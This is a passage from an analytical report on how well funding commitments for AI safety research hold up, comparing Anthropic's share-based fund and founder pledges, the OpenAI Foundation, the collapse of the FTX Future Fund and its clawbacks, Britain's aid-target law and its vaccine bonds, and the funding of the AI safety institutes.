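Besides the fund, all seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the employees pledge shares to charity, which Anthropic matches. The company says these pledges and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares.

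The founders' part is bigger than the fund. According to the holdings listed in Financial Express, they owned about 1.7 billion shares between them in September, worth $141 billion at the offer price of $83, and 80% of that is $113 billion. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) puts the value of the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion at the same price, so the fund's 5% would be worth $75 billion. If Anthropic calculated its 20% on the same basis, the founders account for about 7.5%, which leaves another 7.5% for the employees and the matching shares.

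### Four questions about each arrangement

These sums are far larger than any safety budget an AI company has announced. Whether this money will pay for safety research under a later leader depends on who owns the shares and what the owner has agreed to do with them.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Founders' and employees' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | The Foundation, a charity | An LLC that Anthropic owns | Each person, until they give the shares away |
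| Who can change the purpose? | Its directors, within a broad mission | Probably Anthropic's board | Largely each giver |
| Is there a payout schedule? | None for the $25 billion | None announced | None announced |
| Is any of it reserved for AI safety? | No fixed amount | No | No |

OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic proposes to. The Foundation owns its shares, and OpenAI cannot take them back when it needs money. Anthropic would own the LLC that owns the shares, so its commitment would in effect be to itself. A new board could change what the fund pays for or close it, unless the fund's final rules prevent this. In October, Anthropic said it would explain the governance in the coming months. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement reflected "an intention to do things in the future", according to Boston 25 News.

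Separate ownership helps less if the same people are in charge of both organizations. Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation. If investors or a new chief executive gained enough influence to replace him, the Foundation could change direction along with the company, even though its shares would be safe.

The founders' pledges are better protected against a change of chief executive, because a founder who leaves Anthropic keeps both the shares and the pledge, and a new chief executive has no say over either. But the pledges depend on the seven founders continuing to feel as they do now, and it is hard to see what besides reputation would stop one of them from changing their mind.

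No arrangement has a firm timetable for paying out. American private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.75 billion for a fund of $75 billion. An LLC has no such duty and has to disclose less. Tax law mildly encourages payouts, since Anthropic gets no deduction until the fund passes shares to a public charity, but it sets no deadline.

None of the arrangements reserves anything for AI safety either. Anthropic's explanation for its own fund, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, is that it keeps safety research within the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefits. The article gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address.

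This division leaves a gap for research that mainly helps other people, such as testing a rival's models or publishing methods that anyone can use. A later chief executive would cut this research first. An independent fund would suit it well, but Anthropic has so far not assigned it to the fund or to any protected budget.

### A 60% fall in the share price

Suppose stockholders approve Anthropic's fund and, unlike the real one, it spends only on safety research. It starts with $75 billion in shares and spends 5%, or $3.75 billion, in its first year. The share price then falls by 60% before the next year's grants and stays there. If we ignore the first year's spending to keep the sums simple, the shares are now worth $30 billion.

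| What the fund decided beforehand | Left after the fall | Next year's grants | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 5% of its value each year | $30 billion | $1.5 billion | Indefinitely, but grants keep shrinking |
| Spend $3.75 billion each year | $30 billion | $3.75 billion | 8 years |
| Sell five years' worth of shares first, then spend $3.75 billion each year | $41.25 billion | $3.75 billion | 11 years |

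Under the first rule, the fund never runs out, but the researchers lose 60% of their money at once. Most of them would have to stop their work, and a recruit who understood this would be wary of a five-year project. The second rule protects the researchers at first but uses up the fund in 8 years, instead of the 20 it would have lasted at the old price. The fund can guarantee five years of grants, whatever happens to Anthropic, by selling $18.75 billion of shares at the start. If the share price had doubled instead, this sale would have left the fund with about $131 billion rather than $150 billion. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a fund whose purpose is to keep research going.

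Falls on this scale are plausible. In the months before Anthropic listed, bankers and investors had suggested valuations from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they closed the next day at $88.91. A 5% stake would have lost about $20 billion in those two days.

The board's option to add shares would not help in a slump. If the baseline is the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed, the price would have to rise by 275% from its low before the board could add the first 2%. The terms are also ambiguous about how much the board could add if the price rises. Suppose the company doubles in value to $3 trillion. If each threshold is a further 50% of the baseline, the board could bring the fund to 9% of the shares, or $270 billion. If each 50% rise has to build on the last, the second threshold is $3.375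 trillion and the board could bring the fund to only 7%, or $210 billion. Under either reading, the board could also choose to add nothing. In October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline.

The same fall would do much less damage to the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. The Foundation's shares would drop in value from $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $56 billion, which is still more than twice the $25 billion it has promised. If the Foundation fails to spend the $25 billion, a lack of money is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

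### Does the money grow with the risk?

Such funds make safety depend on commercial success. This is an obvious objection to them, but the link is desirable because a company whose AI models are everywhere can do more harm than one that is failing. Under Anthropic's terms, the fund can grow faster than the company's value. If that value rises by half and the board adds the 2%, the fund's holding more than doubles, from $75 billion to about $158 billion. An ordinary budget would need a new decision for every increase.

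The reply works as long as the company's profits and the danger rise together, which they often will. But a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and they can lose confidence in a company while AI becomes more dangerous. If a careless rival overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic's shares fall and the world needs more safety research. A price war could make powerful models cheap and widely available while ruining their developers' profits. After a serious accident, the fund would shrink just when people wanted it to do more, and the company would probably be cutting its own research too.

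Holding shares also gives a fund's directors a reason to dislike expensive precautions. Suppose the Foundation's directors are considering whether to make OpenAI delay a model, which would reduce the company's value by 10%. Based on the end-2025 figures, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, more than half of its pledge. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay. The requirement to consider only the mission in safety decisions doesn't rule out this reasoning, because the director would be considering the mission.

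The complaint and the reply are both partly right, and a fund can act on both. It can keep some shares, so that it grows if the company does, and steadily sell the rest to pay for several years of research in advance. The sales also reduce what its directors stand to lose from a precaution. The fund could use some of the proceeds to buy shares in other AI companies, in case a rival overtakes the company. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI-driven growth across companies, but its returns would go directly to the public, not to safety research.

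## The FTX Future Fund and the loss of a donor

If AI companies' share prices fell, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would have less to give. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lost all its money. No penalty could have made it keep its promises, because the people running it still wanted to pay but had nothing to pay with.

### What the fund promised and gave

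The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). It belonged to the FTX Foundation, and Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that most of the foundation's money came from FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried.

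By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to add another $25 million soon. Of the 262, 76 were for work on AI and were worth about $20 million, or 15% of the $132 million. Some of the $34 million for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, probably helped AI safety too. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the grants over the fund's whole life at only about $100 million. The totals may differ because, for example, only one includes investments or grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid. Neither total shows how much cash had reached recipients by the autumn.

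The AI grants averaged about $260,000, compared with $500,000 for the fund as a whole. Most of them came through "regrantors", more than a hundred people the fund had given budgets for recommending projects. The fund had set aside over $100 million for this experiment, but creditors can still claim money that has only been budgeted.

On 10 November 2022 the fund's team resigned in an open letter (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The five signatories, including Nick Beckstead and Leopold Aschenbrenner, said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2023 Aschenbrenner contributed to OpenAI's announcement of its 20% compute pledge.

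### Recipients who were still waiting for their money

A grantee with a signed agreement but no money could try to become an unsecured creditor, meaning someone whose claim on the bankrupt company is not backed by any particular asset. The managing counsel of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, explained the process in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The grantee files a claim with the court and waits while the court works out what FTX owns and owes. Only a binding agreement would support a claim, and the counsel warned that there might be nothing left for unsecured creditors, especially those who had never deposited money with FTX.

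FTX said in a 2024 filing that nearly all its customers would get back what it owed them, according to Fortune (2025). Grantees were not customers, so this doesn't show that they received anything. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, has spent more than three years trying to have his $650,000 bonus go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The bankruptcy court ruled in his favour in January 2026, but FTX's side appealed within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). He had worked for the money, so his claim was probably stronger than a grantee's claim to a promised gift. Even a grantee who eventually won would have needed another way to pay salaries in December 2022.

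### Why a court can take back a gift

Suppose a man owes his creditors $100 and has only $60. If he gives $10 to a charity, the creditors will share $50 instead of $60. Bankruptcy law lets a court reverse the gift and return the $10 to the creditors, even if the charity did not know he couldn't pay his debts.

FTX's bankruptcy estate (its remaining assets and the people who manage them for its creditors) could use two kinds of claim to recover money. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which here means from about 11 August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from favouring some creditors over others. The counsel thought the estate would probably ask for this money back, but a commenter on her post had heard from other lawyers that such claims were "very unlikely" to apply to the fund's grantees.

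A fraudulent conveyance claim covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything fraudulent. The estate can win by showing either that the donor meant to cheat its creditors, or that the donor was insolvent at the time and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return. A gift almost always fails the second test, because the donor gets nothing back that creditors could use. This is true even if the gift funded good research, since the research benefits the world and not FTX.

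The fund existed for less than nine months, so every payment it ever made fell within the two years.

A grantee who had received part of a grant could therefore face a claim from the estate while making one against it. For example, a researcher might have been promised $300,000 in three equal instalments, due in May 2022, September 2022 and January 2023. The estate might ask her to return the September payment under either kind of claim and the May payment under the second kind. She might file her own claim for the January payment. By then she would have spent much of the money on rent and salaries, and she would have to decide whether to spend the rest.

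### Grantees who had to pay it back

The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and tried to recover the largest first, so recipients who had been paid in full were less safe than they seemed. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, which summarises the findings of a court-appointed examiner, the lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. They decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, although many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money.

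The biggest known settlement was with Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the amount as $26,786,503, which was everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *habryka's quick takes* quotes the charity regulator's finding that the British charity returned $4.25 million of this, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. If the $70 million includes this settlement, Effective Ventures paid 38% of the total.

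Effective Ventures could pay because it still had enough money, some of it from other donors who agreed to this use. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already spent its grants. It was then the legal home of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. In May 2024 the estate sued the nonprofit for roughly $5 million (Lever, 2024, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). Lightcone says it had offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, then between $700,000 and $900,000, and that the estate had refused without making a counter-offer. The nonprofit called the case "fatally flawed" and asked the court to dismiss it (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The two sides seem to have settled later with financial help from the donor Jaan Tallinn, based on a statement quoted by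 a forum user, CinnasVerses.

The estate's deadline for filing new suits passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that most recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. Some grantees abroad may have to wait longer. One in New Zealand wrote that he would not be completely certain until a six-year limit there ran out. Even people who kept their grants spent at least two years unsure whether they could keep the money.

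### What payment in advance protects against

A researcher who already has the grant money in her bank account is safe if the donor changes his mind. She is less safe if he goes bankrupt, and her risk then depends on when he paid. For example, one donor might pay a five-year, $5 million grant in full at the start, while another pays it in annual instalments of $1 million.

| Donor goes bankrupt after | Full payment at the start | $1 million at the start of each year |
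|---|---|---|
| 18 months | She has received $5 million, and the two-year claim could reach all of it | She has received $2 million, and the claim could reach all of it |
| 30 months | She has received $5 million, and the claim can't reach any of it | She has received $3 million, and the claim could reach $2 million of it |

Early payment is better for her in both cases, but it takes two years to protect her fully. To be completely safe, she would have to leave the money unspent for that long, which would defeat the purpose of the grant. A claim to recover the money also fails if the donor was solvent when he paid and wasn't trying to cheat anyone. A company therefore protects its researchers well by putting money in an independent trust while it can easily pay its debts. If it does so when it is close to collapse, the transfer may only lead to litigation.

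Recipients can rarely tell which kind of donor they have. A law firm that investigated Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, though they were much closer to Bankman-Fried than most grantees were. Effective Ventures has since tightened its donor checks. That should catch some bad donors, but professional investors also failed to detect Bankman-Fried's fraud.

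### How other funders and grantees responded

Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it promised to honour its existing commitments, so the shortage mainly affected new applicants. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited the fund's stranded grantees to apply for emergency money, whether they were still waiting for payment or had received money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy guaranteed nothing and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications because the standard for all its grants was rising.

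One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered covering grantees who had to repay FTX. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this. Another commenter pointed out that insurance could attract lawsuits, because lawyers are more likely to sue someone they know can pay. Large reserves could have the same effect.

Reserves would still help a grantee whose donor simply stopped paying, but there is little sign that grantees have built them. Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, which should stop one project's legal trouble from threatening the others. Lightcone Infrastructure spent about $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025 and raised almost exactly that much in donations. It then told supporters it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. It was relying on private individuals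 because many of the institutions that once funded it had stopped or were giving much less, for political or institutional reasons.

### One donor or three

Having several donors is the usual protection against losing one. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of failing in any year and never returns after failing. A single donor has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years. Now suppose three donors each provide a third of the budget and their failures are independent, so one donor's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing.

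| Share of the budget still coming after five years | One donor | Three independent donors |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 59% | 21% |
| Two thirds | – | 43% |
| One third | – | 30% |
| None | 41% | 7% |

On average, a team keeps the same amount of money with three donors as with one. With three, it is more likely to lose some funding, but its chance of losing everything falls from 41% to 7%. Most teams would prefer this, since they can survive a smaller budget by dropping a project but can't survive with no funding at all.

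The 7% figure assumes that the donors fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each donor's risk is shared, because each year there is a 5% chance of a crash that ruins all three. Each donor also has a separate 5.3% chance of failing in a year without a crash, which keeps its total annual risk at 10%. The team's chance of losing all three donors within five years is then about 24%. If the whole risk is shared, the chance is 41%, the same as with one donor.

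Donors' fortunes fell together in 2022, even though they came from different industries. The main donors to Open Philanthropy, the organisation best placed to rescue the fund's grantees, made their money from Facebook, now Meta. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) says that Open Philanthropy's available assets "lost almost half their value" over the year. When Open Philanthropy ended its pause in January 2023, it attributed its higher standard for grants to the fall in Meta's shares as well as the loss of FTX.

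AI safety donors may now be more likely to lose money at the same time. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth $113 billion at the offer price. Giving away 1% of that each year would provide $1.1 billion, compared with the roughly $650 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended across all its causes in 2022. Nobody has reserved the founders' money for AI safety, but if even a modest part of it went there, many research teams would depend on one company's share price. Grants from several founders or employees would look like separate sources of income but could all shrink in the same month. Adding a donor with OpenAI shares would help if the two companies were taking customers from each other, but not if investors lost faith in AI as a whole.

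A fall in the value of a donor's shares need not be as destructive as FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy gave away more in 2022 than in 2021 despite its losses, although it cut a planned $500 million for global health charities to $350 million. Donors can keep their promises through a bad year if those promises are small compared with their wealth. A founder who only owns shares also has no customers to repay, so a fall in the share price would reduce future grants without giving anyone a reason to demand the return of old ones. A team that already has two donors with AI shares would benefit most from a third whose money comes from somewhere else, such as a government.

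## Government pledges: British aid, vaccine bonds and AI safety institutes

A government can tax and borrow, so it is much less likely than FTX to run out of money. It is more likely to change its mind, since voters replace its leaders every few years. Britain has made two long-term promises of aid to poor countries, with very different results. A law requires every future government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but governments of both main parties have since missed that target on purpose. Britain also signed a pledge to pay for vaccines, and investors treat that pledge much like a debt.

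### A law that told ministers to explain themselves

The United Nations adopted the 0.7% target in 1970 as a recommendation. In 2005 Britain promised to reach it by 2013, and did so by raising its aid from £5.9 billion to £11.4 billion, according to *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a report by ICAI, the public watchdog for British aid. All three main parties promised before the 2010 election to write the target into law, and Parliament passed the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* in March 2015.

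Section 1 of the Act requires a minister to ensure that Britain meets the target in 2015 and every later calendar year. If the annual figures show a miss, section 2 requires the minister to send Parliament a statement. The minister must explain the failure, referring where relevant to the economy, the public finances or events abroad, and describe any steps taken to meet the target the following year. Section 3 is what lawyers call an ouster clause, because it keeps the courts out. It makes the statement the only means of holding the minister to account and provides that missing the target does not make anything the government does unlawful.

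The penalty for breaking the promise was therefore some embarrassment and a short written explanation. Fox (2025) recounts in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* that supporters of the bill thought the embarrassment would be enough. Few members of Parliament examined this closely. The House of Commons committee approved sections 2 and 3 in five minutes without a vote. A different committee had warned in 2010 that a nearly identical draft gave governments an easy excuse by listing acceptable reasons for failure in advance. In the House of Lords, Lord Forsyth pointed out that the bill only created a duty to tell Parliament about a failure and give a reason.

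Britain met the target every year from 2015 to 2020, under three prime ministers. It had also met it in 2013 and 2014, before the target became law. Agreement between the parties, rather than the law, explains both periods. The government also treated the target as a maximum, trying to hit 0.70% to within about £100 million in either direction, so the good years gave aid agencies little protection against a future cut.

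### The cuts of 2020 and 2025

In November 2020, during the deep slump caused by the pandemic, Boris Johnson's government announced that it would cut aid from 0.7% of national income to 0.5% in 2021, as "a temporary measure". Ministers first said they would probably need to change the law, but by March they had decided that they didn't. In July 2021 the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said aid would return to 0.7% once official forecasts showed that the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and that debt was falling, both "on a sustainable basis". He did not define "sustainable". The Commons approved these tests by 333 to 298 in a non-binding vote, with Johnson's predecessor, Theresa May, voting against them.

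Labour won the 2024 election with a promise to restore aid to 0.7% of national income as soon as the public finances allowed. In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that aid would instead fall to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. The Treasury put the saving at £6.5 billion compared with keeping aid at 0.5%, a large incentive to cut when missing the target meant only an awkward statement to Parliament.

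| Year | Aid as a share of national income | Share of the legal target | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 0.7% | 100% | Cameron, May, Johnson |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 71% | Johnson |
| 2022 | 0.51% | 73% | Johnson, Truss, Sunak |
| 2023 | 0.58% | 83% | Sunak |
| 2024 | 0.5% | 71% | Sunak, Starmer |
| 2025 (provisional) | 0.43% | 61% | Starmer |
| 2027 (plan) | 0.3% | 43% | Announced by Starmer |

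The figure for 2025 comes from Nation.Cymru's *Minister declines to commit to maintaining slashed level of aid spending* (2026), and the others come from ICAI. The rise in 2022 and 2023 is less generous than it looks, because international rules let a donor count some of the cost of housing refugees at home, and the Treasury added £2.5 billion over two years to offset that cost. By 2025 about a fifth of British aid went on refugees and asylum seekers in Britain, according to the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. If the share was the same in 2024, aid spent abroad was only about 0.4% of national income.

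Two charities went to court. The International Planned Parenthood Federation, which lost money in the first round of cuts, sought a judicial review in 2021, but the High Court refused to let the case proceed. Accounts of the reasons differ. ICAI reports that the court thought the government was acting within the Act. According to *Judge denies legal challenge against FCDO over UK aid cuts* (Worley, 2021), the Federation said the judge found that it had applied too late and that the government was entitled to cancel contracts. If the case would have failed anyway on the grounds the Federation described, it is a weak precedent on the ouster clause.

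The ONE Campaign threatened to sue in 2025 but gave up, for reasons it explains in Bond's *Ministers are hiding behind a legal loophole* (2025). Its lawyers thought its argument was strong, but they saw a 50% risk that the ouster clause would stop a court from hearing it. The group also worried that a defeated government would change the law. It did obtain a letter confirming that the cut was temporary, a few weeks after the development minister had called 0.3% "the new normal", but the letter set no date for a return to 0.7%.

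Without the ouster clause, ministers would probably have had to amend or repeal the Act, which takes votes in both Houses. Starmer had a large majority and could have won them. In 2021 it would have been harder, since the government's margin in the Commons was only 35 and senior members of the Lords objected to its avoiding a proper bill. An enforceable law would therefore have delayed the cuts and made them more conspicuous, but it would not have ruled them out. (A company under a legal duty to spend is in a weaker position, because it cannot pass an Act to release itself.)

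The next prime minister did not reopen the question. In July 2026, shortly before Starmer left office, his government published detailed cuts on the last day before the Commons' summer break. Devpolicy Blog's *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (2026) calculates that aid to sub-Saharan Africa will fall by 56% by 2028–29, and that Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania will each lose more than 90% of their direct aid. Andy Burnham then became prime minister. Asked about the 0.3% in November, one of his ministers wrote in UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026) that the government had fixed aid budgets in cash, so the share might be above or below 0.3% in any year.

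UK aid looks likely to fall below the target of 0.3% of national income in 2027. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* estimates a shortfall of £412 million that year. ICAI expects 0.3% to be worth about £9.4 billion, so the shortfall would reduce aid to roughly 0.29%. The minister's defence of fixed cash budgets is reasonable, because departments can plan better when a new economic forecast doesn't change their money. But unlike a percentage target, a cash budget doesn't rise automatically when the country gets richer, so somebody has to raise it.

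### How a vaccine bond works

In September 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, launched the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm). Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Bill Gates had pledged $4 billion between them (Boseley, 2005, *Brown wins $4bn vaccine pledge*). IFFIm is a British charity with no employees that raises money for Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The World Bank manages IFFIm's finances.

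The process starts when a government signs a legally binding agreement to pay IFFIm a series of sums over many years. Britain's founding pledge was about £1.38 billion over 20 years. The agreements let a donor pay somewhat less if countries in an agreed group fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund, but not merely because the donor's priorities have changed.

IFFIm then borrows against the future payments by selling bonds. In June 2025 it sold bonds with a face value of £300 million for £299.9 million (IFFIm, 2025). The bonds pay 4.25% interest a year, and IFFIm will repay the £300 million on 28 February 2028.

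Gavi can spend the money at once. IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for 2025 records payments of $440 million to Gavi that year and about $6.6 billion since 2006. The donors' yearly payments then cover the interest and repay the bonds. Interest on the June bond comes to roughly £35 million over its life, so donors will pay about £335 million for £300 million of vaccines. If a bond falls due before enough of the donors' money has arrived, IFFIm can sell a new one to repay it.

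Britain very probably kept paying on time through the aid cuts, though the evidence is indirect. A missed payment would have been a default by one of the founding donors, and the rating agencies would almost certainly have reacted. In June 2025, four months after Starmer's announcement, all three main agencies rated IFFIm in the AA range, close to the top, and investors lent it money for almost three years. A month earlier, in a profile of Britain, IFFIm (2025) had praised its "continued financial commitments", but this adds little because a charity, unlike a lender, has reason to avoid criticising a major donor.

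The government's other promises to the same vaccine alliance, Gavi, were less secure. Later that June it pledged £1.25 billion, which Bond's *UK Gavi pledge* (2025) notes was lower than in previous years. The ONE Campaign puts the drop at £400 million. The comparison is slightly inexact because donors can route part of their Gavi pledges through IFFIm. Still, the government seems to have left the signed pledge alone while cutting vaccine money wherever it had a choice.

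### Why a minister would keep paying

The two promises differ mainly in what happens if a minister stops paying.

| | 0.7% target | Vaccine pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a claim to the money? | Nobody in particular | IFFIm, which needs it to repay bondholders |
| When does the spending happen? | After each year's budget decision | Before most of the government's payments |
| What does stopping save? | The full amount | The full amount |
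| What does stopping cost? | A statement to Parliament | A default, and possibly dearer borrowing |

Bondholders matter because they are outside creditors who don't depend on the government and can refuse to lend again. Aid charities often depend on the ministry they might want to sue.

Because the spending comes early, nurses have already given the vaccines by the time a successor takes office. The successor can still refuse to make the pledged payments, but can't undo the vaccinations. Investors bear the remaining risk.

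A government that skipped a vaccine payment would probably suffer most from the damage to its standing as a borrower. Suppose it sells £300 billion of its own bonds every year and saves £100 million by skipping the payment. If this raised its interest rate by only 0.05 percentage points, the extra interest on one year's bonds would be £150 million a year until those bonds matured. Nobody knows whether lenders would react that strongly, as they might see a vaccine pledge as a special case, but a finance minister who skipped the payment would be taking a large gamble. Missing the aid target carries no such risk, because a government that spends less on aid has more left for its creditors.

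A newly announced pledge is only a promise until the government signs an agreement. At a summit in June 2025, donors promised IFFIm new money for 2026 to 2030, but IFFIm recognised no new pledges in its accounts that year. IFFIm announced a total of $926 million, but the figure in its accounts is $767 million.

### What it costs, and who pays

IFFIm expected from the start to pay more to borrow than its donors would, but the difference has been small. Its bonds have cost on average 0.36 percentage points above a standard interest rate, compared with 0.26 for its donors. On £300 million, the extra 0.1 points comes to £300,000 a year, which can be seen as the price of a promise that later ministers will find hard to break. The donors' figure is an average, so the extra cost would be higher for a government that can borrow especially cheaply.

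Most of the interest, though, is the cost of having the money early, which a donor would pay on any loan. That cost is worth paying for vaccines, because a child who catches measles this year gets no benefit from a dose bought in 2035. The case for paying it is weaker when the spending could wait.

A more serious complaint is that later governments have to pay for choices they did not make. IFFIm (2022) advertises the arrangement to donors as a way to spread their contributions over future years while having an immediate effect. The minister who makes the pledge gets credit for vaccines that a successor has to pay for. If that successor needs to save money, the cuts must also fall entirely on spending that isn't protected. Suppose an aid budget of £15 billion includes £3 billion of binding pledges, and a new government cuts it to £9 billion. The total falls by 40%, but the unprotected part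 falls by half, from £12 billion to £6 billion. The more pledges a government makes binding, the deeper the cuts to everything else, and the more tempting it becomes to attack the binding pledges too.

It helps if the amount of money is fixed but its use can change. When the COVID-19 vaccine programme closed, Gavi still had $480 million that IFFIm had sent for it. The donors, Gavi and IFFIm agreed to move the money to other work, including vaccine manufacturing in Africa and a programme to catch up on routine vaccinations slowed by the pandemic. A later government can therefore help correct a bad plan, but it can't do so alone or keep the money.

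### Can one parliament bind the next?

In the traditional British view, one Parliament cannot bind a later one. Parliament can repeal any ordinary Act by passing another, so a clause saying that nobody may ever lower the aid target could itself be repealed. American courts and scholars mostly apply a similar rule to Congress. The usual democratic justification is that voters should not have to live under a policy most of them now reject merely because an earlier majority wanted to protect it.

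Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that neither the American constitution nor good policy requires the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Legislatures already do this when they borrow, sign contracts or start wars, and these choices can be harder to reverse than a statute. If a legislature may leave the next one a debt, it is odd to forbid it from leaving a law that is hard to repeal. One reply is that borrowing brings in money from a lender, while politicians may give up nothing when they entrench a law, so they would do it too often.

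Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politicians can make a policy last without formal rules against repeal, and often do so by changing who votes, who organises or who benefits. A programme that many people come to depend on may be safer than one that a statute declares permanent. British aid has few such defenders, because the people who lose most from the cuts live abroad and cannot vote in British elections. IFFIm gave the vaccine programme a second group of defenders by bringing in investors.

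If Parliament can repeal anything, it could also repeal its debts, so lenders must have some reason to think that it won't. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast concluded that the English Crown could borrow more after the revolution of 1688 because it had lost the power to cheat its lenders. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and sometimes failed to repay. After the revolution, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament, where many members came from the class that lent the money. Judges also became harder to dismiss. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

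The evidence comes from one country during a period when much else changed, including its banks and its wars, so it can't show how much of the fall in interest rates was due to divided power. Divided power also protects a commitment only if the second body has both a veto and a reason to use it. A modern British prime minister usually controls the House of Commons, and in 2021 Johnson's government did not even need a binding vote there to suspend the aid target.

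### The AI safety institutes

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test powerful models and study their risks. Each government housed its institute in an existing public body, and voters replaced both governments within about a year.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded under | Rishi Sunak | Joe Biden |
| Early promise of money | The 2024–25 amount every year until 2030, if still needed | Up to $10 million from Congress in March 2024 |
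| Change of government | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| New emphasis | Crime and national security | Industry standards, national security and foreign models |

Sunak's government made the longer promise, but the institute had to show that it still needed the money, and ministers would decide whether it had. The promise was not written into law. When Labour took over, it kept the institute but changed its purpose. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich, and ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes a focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* was more sceptical, because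 "safety" had also covered misinformation and the wider effects of AI on society. The institute would still test powerful models. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025), it would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

The institute has kept its funding despite changing its name. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it received £240 million in the multi-year Spending Review of June 2025. This was part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine says covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year. But the review set day-to-day budgets, which normally pay for salaries, only as far as 2028–29. If the institute must spend the money by then, it has £80 million a year for three years and nothing promised for the fourth. A researcher deciding whether to leave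 a well-paid job at an AI company would want to know whether the funding covers that fourth year.

If the cost of hiring AI researchers rises by 10% a year, £60 million in the fourth year buys what £45 million bought in the first. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so a different government may well control the last budget. It could cut the institute without passing a law or even writing to Parliament, which the aid target requires.

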